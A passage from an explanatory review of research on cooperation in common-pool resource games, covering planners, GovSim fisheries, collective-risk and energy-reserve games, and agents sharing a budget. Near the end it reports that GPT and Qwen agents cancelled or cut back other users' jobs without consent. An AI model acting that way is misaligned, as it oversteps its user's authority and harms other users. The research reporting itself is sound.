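A calculation from the formula suggests that the simple rule can still reward a free rider. If one player never repays and the other three always repay 80% of their offers, the three keep rebuilding the pool, which keeps bringing the free rider back in. The free rider averages about 20 flowers a round, while each of the others keeps about 11. Had all four repaid 71%, each would have kept 14. If the other three repay only 71%, the pool stays at about 150 after the first round and the free rider gets almost nothing more. A player who never repays therefore gains only if the others repay more than their share.

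Knowing how much to repay was not enough either. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, half under the retrained planner and half under proportional sharing. The researchers told the proportional-sharing groups that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. Those groups still earned less than the planner groups in all three games, and their earnings fell from the first game to the third, while earnings under the planner rose. The researchers had also told them that each player could be better off keeping more, which may have tempted some to do so.

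### Would learning players repay?

No player in these experiments learned to repay through reinforcement learning. The imitations copied human behaviour, and the people brought whatever habits of trust and fairness they already had. The results therefore help explain why people keep repaying, but they do not show that learning agents would discover repayment themselves.

Judging from the game's rules, learners could fail in two ways. Learners that start by repaying random shares would return about half of each offer. If the manager handed out the whole pool every round, it would shrink by 30% a round and hold less than one flower after fifteen rounds. As in the water network, early collapses would leave the agents with little experience of the rewards of a lasting pool.

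Agents with a team reward might instead repay too much, for the same reason that the team-rewarded fishers caught too little. If agents choose repayments at random half of the time, they must repay about 93% on the other rounds to average 71%. If they kept repaying that much after exploration stopped, the pool would stay full but they would earn only a quarter of what they could. Researchers could test both predictions by replacing the imitations with learners.

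### Many small pools on a network

In June 2026, Oin, Zou and Wang published *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, which uses a version of the game with many overlapping pools. Fifty simulated players sit on a network, with an average of four neighbours each. Each player has a pool that it shares with its neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's pool, so a player with four neighbours belongs to five pools.

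At each step, players either cooperate or defect. A cooperator with d neighbours contributes d + 1 units plus half of any units it holds above that, spread evenly over its pools. A player with fewer than d + 1 units cannot cooperate. Each pool grows by 50%, up to a limit that depends on how many of its members cooperate, and the manager divides it among them. Everyone must also cover upkeep.

Each player picks a random neighbour and may copy its strategy, so these players are not reinforcement learners either. The better the neighbour is doing, the more likely the player is to copy it.

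When every pool divided its contents equally, cooperation and resources fell almost to zero. With proportional shares, about half of the players cooperated, and the Gini coefficient rose to about 0.65. Defectors received nothing and soon became too poor to cooperate. For example, a player with four neighbours starts with 20 units and loses more than 4 per step to upkeep. Without income, after four steps it has less than the 5 units it needs to cooperate.

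Oin and colleagues trained a planner with reinforcement learning to maximise the players' average resources. In 200-step tests on networks where a few players have many neighbours, nearly everyone ended up cooperating and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. When the researchers made everyone cooperate and divided every pool equally, the coefficient was still 0.28, because well-connected players belong to more pools. Most of the inequality that remained under the planner therefore comes from the network.

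When the planner learned by trial and error alone, none of eight training runs succeeded, and only about 5% of players cooperated. Training succeeded in seven of eight runs when the planner also learned to imitate three hand-written rules, including a version of Koster and colleagues' simple rule. It failed every time when the planner had only equal and proportional sharing to imitate. Oin and colleagues explain that bad early decisions can push players into low cooperation, from which they rarely recover. The planner faced much the same difficulty as many of the learning agents in earlier sections.

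It also did less well on new networks over 20,000 steps, where cooperation eventually declined on two of the four network types. A simpler rule that the researchers derived from its behaviour sustained cooperation on all four. In pools centred on players with two neighbours, this rule sometimes reserves almost half of the pool for the central player. Around players with three to six neighbours, it shares the pool almost entirely in proportion to contributions. Around the best-connected players, it splits as much as a third of the pool equally.

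Players in this model can waste resources even when cooperation is high. The researchers calculate that when everyone has four neighbours and cooperates, contributions of about 224 units per pool would grow to 336, but a pool can hold only 250. Contributions of 167 would be enough to fill it. Players cannot choose to contribute less, because cooperating means contributing a fixed share of their holdings. The cooperation rate does not measure this excess.

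### What the players still decide

These planners arguably replace strategy among the players. They choose the split and respond to defectors, which the fishers had to work out for themselves. They also make it easy to cut off a user, which is hard in a fishery. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their game differs from the classic problem because players cannot draw freely from the pool. They compare the manager's offers to quotas.

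But the planner cannot make anybody repay. Players were free to keep everything in every round, and under equal sharing 95% of groups lost the pool. How the manager divided the flowers changed what players chose to do, so strategy among the players still mattered. The simple rule also needs no neural network. Players saw everyone's repayments after each round, so a group could in principle apply the rule itself, much as the communities Ostrom studied applied their own rules.

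The experiments do not test whether a group would do that, because players had no way to talk, vote or punish one another. Researchers could let groups choose their own rule, or remove the planner halfway through a game and see whether people keep repaying.

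## Language-model agents in shared-resource games

Trial-and-error learning could explain many of the failures described so far. Agents trained in a game had to cope with other learners' random moves, had trouble telling which action earned a shared reward, and often ruined the resource before they could see the benefits of restraint. A prompted language model instead reads the rules, can work out the consequences before it acts, and in some games can talk to the other players. Rewards from the game do not change its network, so if such agents still deplete the resource or leave it unused, exploration during training cannot be the cause.

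### GovSim's lake, fished by language models

When Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024, most groups of language-model agents they tested exhausted the shared resource. Only the largest models, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, sustained it for the full twelve months. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* confirmed this pattern for the fishery in 2025, with three runs per model, and added newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Each group was five copies of one model, and the copies could talk to each other after each month's catch.

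The table shows six of the models. The last column comes from runs with one extra sentence in the prompt, based on universalisation, the idea behind Kant-Q. The sentence states the sustainable catch and warns that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more.

| Model | Months survived | Year's catch per agent (best: 120 tons) | Over-usage | Year's catch with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
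| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120 | 0% | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 | 0% | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71 | 0% | 116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 23 | 100% | 74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 23 | 87% | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 | 100% | 120 |

Groups that took more than about 70% of the fish in the first month typically collapsed within one or two months, while those that took less than 50% lasted the year. The researchers attribute the early collapses mainly to agents being unable to talk before the first catch. But a group can recover from a first catch of 70 tons, because the remaining 30 tons double to 60 and a month without fishing then refills the lake. The Llama-3 groups still had fish in the second month, after they had talked, and depleted them anyway. A large first catch may therefore be as much a sign of a weak model as the cause of the collapse.

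GPT-4o groups instead fished too little. They kept the lake alive with no over-usage, but each agent caught only about 6 tons a month, and the group gave up 40% of what it could have taken. This underfishing is much milder than the team-rewarded learners' 2 tons a year, and it has a different cause, since no agent here had to leave room for random catches during training. The agents may not have known how much they could safely take. With the extra sentence, they caught almost the full yield, but this improvement is weak evidence of moral reasoning because the sentence states the safe amount. Given the same sentence, groups of the two Llama-3 models went from overfishing to underfishing. They lasted the year but took only 55% to 62% of the possible catch.

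In another experiment, one GPT-4o-mini agent, which tends to take 20 tons at the start, played with four agents that take 10. After some discussion, it agreed to cut back. With four DeepSeek-V3 partners, the stock lasted all year, but with four GPT-4-turbo partners it lasted only 3.7 months on average. Promises to cut back were probably not enough because the stock was already too low for all five agents to keep taking a fair share of 10 tons each. The first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which grow to 80. If each agent then takes 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 60, then 20, and runs out in the fourth month. The DeepSeek-V3 agents took less than 10 tons when the stock was too low to sustain that catch.

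The wording of the task also affected the results. In a version with the same mathematics, the agents had to take out rubbish before it filled a shared house. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents, which had emptied the lake in one month, kept the house livable for twelve. Some agents also suggested rotas, but none did in the fishing version.

### Paying the same share at every risk

The 10-ton habit fails once the lake is no longer full. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested directly for such habits in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using newer models and a game in which the right contribution depends on the level of danger.

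In the *collective-risk game*, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and then everyone sees all the contributions. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p. Nothing regrows in this game, but as in the pool that needs repayment, players protect the group by giving something up.

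An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal at p = ½, so a group that wants the highest average payoff should pay nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 units when it is above. Human groups in the original version of the experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

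Huynh and colleagues had six copies of each model play ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0 to 100%.

| Model | Paid per player at zero risk | The same, when told only its own payoff matters | Games reaching the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
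| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Best possible | 0 | 0 | | 25.5 |

Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every risk above zero. GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing when there was no risk, but it contributed as much at 10% risk as at 90%. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups repeatedly fell just short of the target. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both had perfect success rates, but Grok's players gave away nearly everything they had, often when the pool was already full. This excessive giving is the counterpart of over-restraint in the fishing game, and the success rate doesn't reveal it, just as survival didn't reveal that some fishers were idle.

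Part of the rigidity may come from the instructions. The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but did not give players a personal goal. Neutral wording alone changed little, but when the prompt also said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini nearly stopped paying when there was no risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded clearly to the size of the risk, paying about 8 units at 10% risk and 20 at 90%.

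In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying the equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but they kept paying the same amount in the game. Ignorance of the payoffs therefore does not explain the rest of their behavior. A very cautious player could do this deliberately, since it might prefer a certain 20 units to a small chance of losing everything. But caution cannot justify paying when the risk is zero or the outcome is already settled.

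The models reacted more to other players than to risk. For all but Grok, the type of scripted partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. The models still rarely found the best reply to their partners. They played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all of those the best play happened to be the equal share. With five partners who never contributed, the target was out of reach, yet Qwen and Grok each put in about 30 of their 40 units, including 11 or 12 after success had become arithmetically impossible. Some of this waste may be due to miscounting, because players had to add up the pool themselves.

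Contributing only the exact share also leaves a group with no margin. Groups of only Gemini agents never missed the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If the Qwen agent skips its last contribution at 90% risk, for example, it saves 2 units, but the pool stops at 118 and each Gemini player's expected payoff drops from 20 units to 2. The others cannot make up the difference in time because all six choose at once. Groups of Claude or Grok agents, which tend to contribute more than their share, covered the shortfall.

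### Draining a reserve that the agents will need later

In both of those games, agents can easily work out an equal share. In the energy reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built, agents start from their own needs instead and overdraw.

Four agents each need 10 kWh of electricity at night and have a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, which they can store in a private battery or add to the shared reserve. If each agent stores its whole surplus in its battery, it still lacks 2.75 kWh, so covering the shortfall for all four takes 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30, the level at which it regrows fastest. Agents can also switch off some of their demand, and the public grid covers whatever the reserve cannot supply. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to keep its own service running and a warning that heavy use may reduce future capacity for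 everyone. Unlike the GovSim fishers, these agents cannot talk or see what the others take.

Only the reserve's regrowth rate differed between settings. The table shows how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, averaged over 24 rounds, with ten runs per setting.

| Agents | Demand equals peak regrowth | 10% above | 20% above | 20% above, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 13% | 39% | 46% |
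| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.5% | 24% | 46% | 10% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 36% | 58% | 58% |

The agents preserved the reserve when it could meet their demand, but this took no sacrifice. In the scarcest setting, the reserve regrew by at most 9.17 kWh a round. The agents could have held it steady by each saving about 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of their night-time demand. Instead, 29 of 30 runs with normal reasoning effort ended with an effectively empty reserve. The agents themselves bore the consequences, needing at least 93% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run.

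To see whether selfishness alone could explain this, the researchers calculated what selfish optimisers would do in the same setting. Optimisers with a discount factor of 0.95 kept the reserve at its most productive level, while those with a factor of 0.90 drained it about as badly as Grok did. The language-model agents behaved as if they cared too little about later rounds, though the researchers stress that poor planning, misunderstanding of the regrowth or failed coordination would produce the same behaviour. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but did not help the other two, so too little reasoning cannot be the whole explanation either.

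### Strategies written once, then copied

The agents in these studies chose a move every round. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead had three models write complete strategies in words and turn them into programs, which then played without further input from the models. The programs respond to events only in ways the models specified beforehand, and they are neither trained policies nor prompted agents.

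Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 prosocial strategies per game, for users who wanted the best for the group, and 512 for selfish users. In the shared-resource game, n players share a stock S and each take either S/(2n) or S/n. If everyone takes the smaller amount from a full stock, it recovers completely, and if everyone takes the larger amount, it is gone after one round. Claude's and GPT's prosocial strategies did well in groups of every size, but Gemini's were less restrained. In groups of 64, Gemini's prosocial strategies got only halfway up the possible range of welfare, even with no selfish strategies in the group.

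In the collective-risk version, the prosocial strategies kept contributing even when enough other players already were. Everyone gets 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and each player that doesn't contribute keeps 1 more. Four players therefore average 2.5 when two contribute and only 2 when all four do. So groups generally earned the most when about half of their strategies came from selfish prompts.

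Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. When users played the shared-resource game in groups of four, 56% ended up with prosocial strategies and welfare reached 91% of its possible range. In groups of 64, the prosocial share fell to 19% and welfare to 15%. They suggest that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whose high earnings lead others to copy them. In a large group, cooperators nearly always play alongside someone who earns more by taking more.

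Huynh and colleagues found a similar effect with groups that always had six players. When players could copy only others in their own group, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed less than its neighbours, and groups reached the target less often than groups of randomly chosen models. When 30 agents mixed between groups, imitation favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly an equal share, at moderate and high risk, but it still favoured Qwen at low risk.

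### People in the same orchard

Human players are a useful comparison for language-model agents because they can also read the rules and reason about them. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón et al., 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in an adapted Melting Pot orchard, where apples regrow only near other apples. The orchard had six trees and room for 64 apples. Each group shared it with a bot trained by reinforcement learning, which harvested without regard for future supply.

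The groups played nine scenarios of about 250 steps, in order of difficulty. One to three times per scenario, the researchers removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, except on trees that had only one left. Some groups could communicate, with people using short voice messages and GPT-4 agents using text. The GPT-4 agents received a written description of their surroundings and carried lessons in memory from one scenario to the next.

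People had more apples and trees left at the end than the GPT-4 agents, which tended to exhaust both. Talking made little difference to people but helped the agents considerably, though they still did worse than people. People and agents picked apples at similar intervals, so people do not seem to have saved the trees by going without apples. The researchers think that people spared the last apples on a tree, while the agents took them. They also suspect that players who could talk kept the exploitative bot away from the apples, since equality fell slightly in those groups.

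The researchers then had people play a harder version, with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps. On average, about 60% of the trees and a quarter of the apples survived. GPT-4 agents did not play this version because they had already exhausted the easier one before step 250. The comparison covers only one model, which is now old. It played from text descriptions while people saw the screen, so some of the gap may come from perception rather than strategy.

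People do not always manage shared resources well. In *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026), 351 participants played three resource games in a row, each with three computer partners that together played tit-for-tat. Participants could earn the most by sustaining the resource. Most improved with practice, but by the third game only 9% had found a sustainable strategy that beat taking as much as they could early on.

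The researchers attribute that failure partly to difficulty in learning how the resource and the partners would respond. Uncooperative partners cannot explain it, because partners were uncooperative only if the participant made them so. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had told their players that a tree dies once its last apple is gone, which suggests a simple rule that anyone can follow at once. This may be one reason people did so much better in the orchard. People, like the trained agents in earlier sections, find it hard to learn from experience when restraint benefits them.

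### One budget and a separate agent for each user

In the games above, each agent plays for itself. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, each agent serves a different user, and the agents share something that people might really share, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. None of these resources regrows, so the agents have to divide them well but don't have to sustain them.

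In the budget test, 4 to 16 researchers each give an agent a list of jobs to run overnight. Together the jobs need more computing than the shared budget allows, so some must be dropped. The score is the value of the finished work as a share of the highest value achievable. Paliskara and colleagues compared the scores of a team of agents with those of a single coordinating agent that serves every researcher.

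| Model | Team without messages | Team with messages | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once during the run. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did, which for Sonnet means fewer than two active agents per team. Team size may not account for the whole decline, because teams of different sizes worked on different sets of jobs. The score counts only finished work, so unused budget was worth nothing, even though leaving it unused can look like restraint. Teams also wasted budget on jobs they never completed, which was even more closely associated with low scores.

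GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite problem. They cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, because at least one agent was setting priorities, but few users would want other agents to cancel their jobs.

Adding a team lead helped at every team size. The lead had no jobs of its own and either gave advice or held the only controls. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight Claude agents did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. These results fit the idea that no agent in the stalled teams took responsibility for the whole budget.

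Agents did not always need a coordinator. In a related test, four agents had to get software fixes tested and merged before a deadline, without enough time to finish them all. The teams achieved about 80% of the possible value, and the coordinators achieved a little over 90%. Opus 5 agents outperformed their coordinator once they knew the release manager's priority order. To do so, Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the last fix on the list.

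More communication did not reliably help either. In the clinic, agents for urgent patients had to book same-day appointments and move routine ones to make room. Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent knew all the relevant facts by the end, but no agent had made the booking. The teams' success rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when they were explicitly instructed to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.
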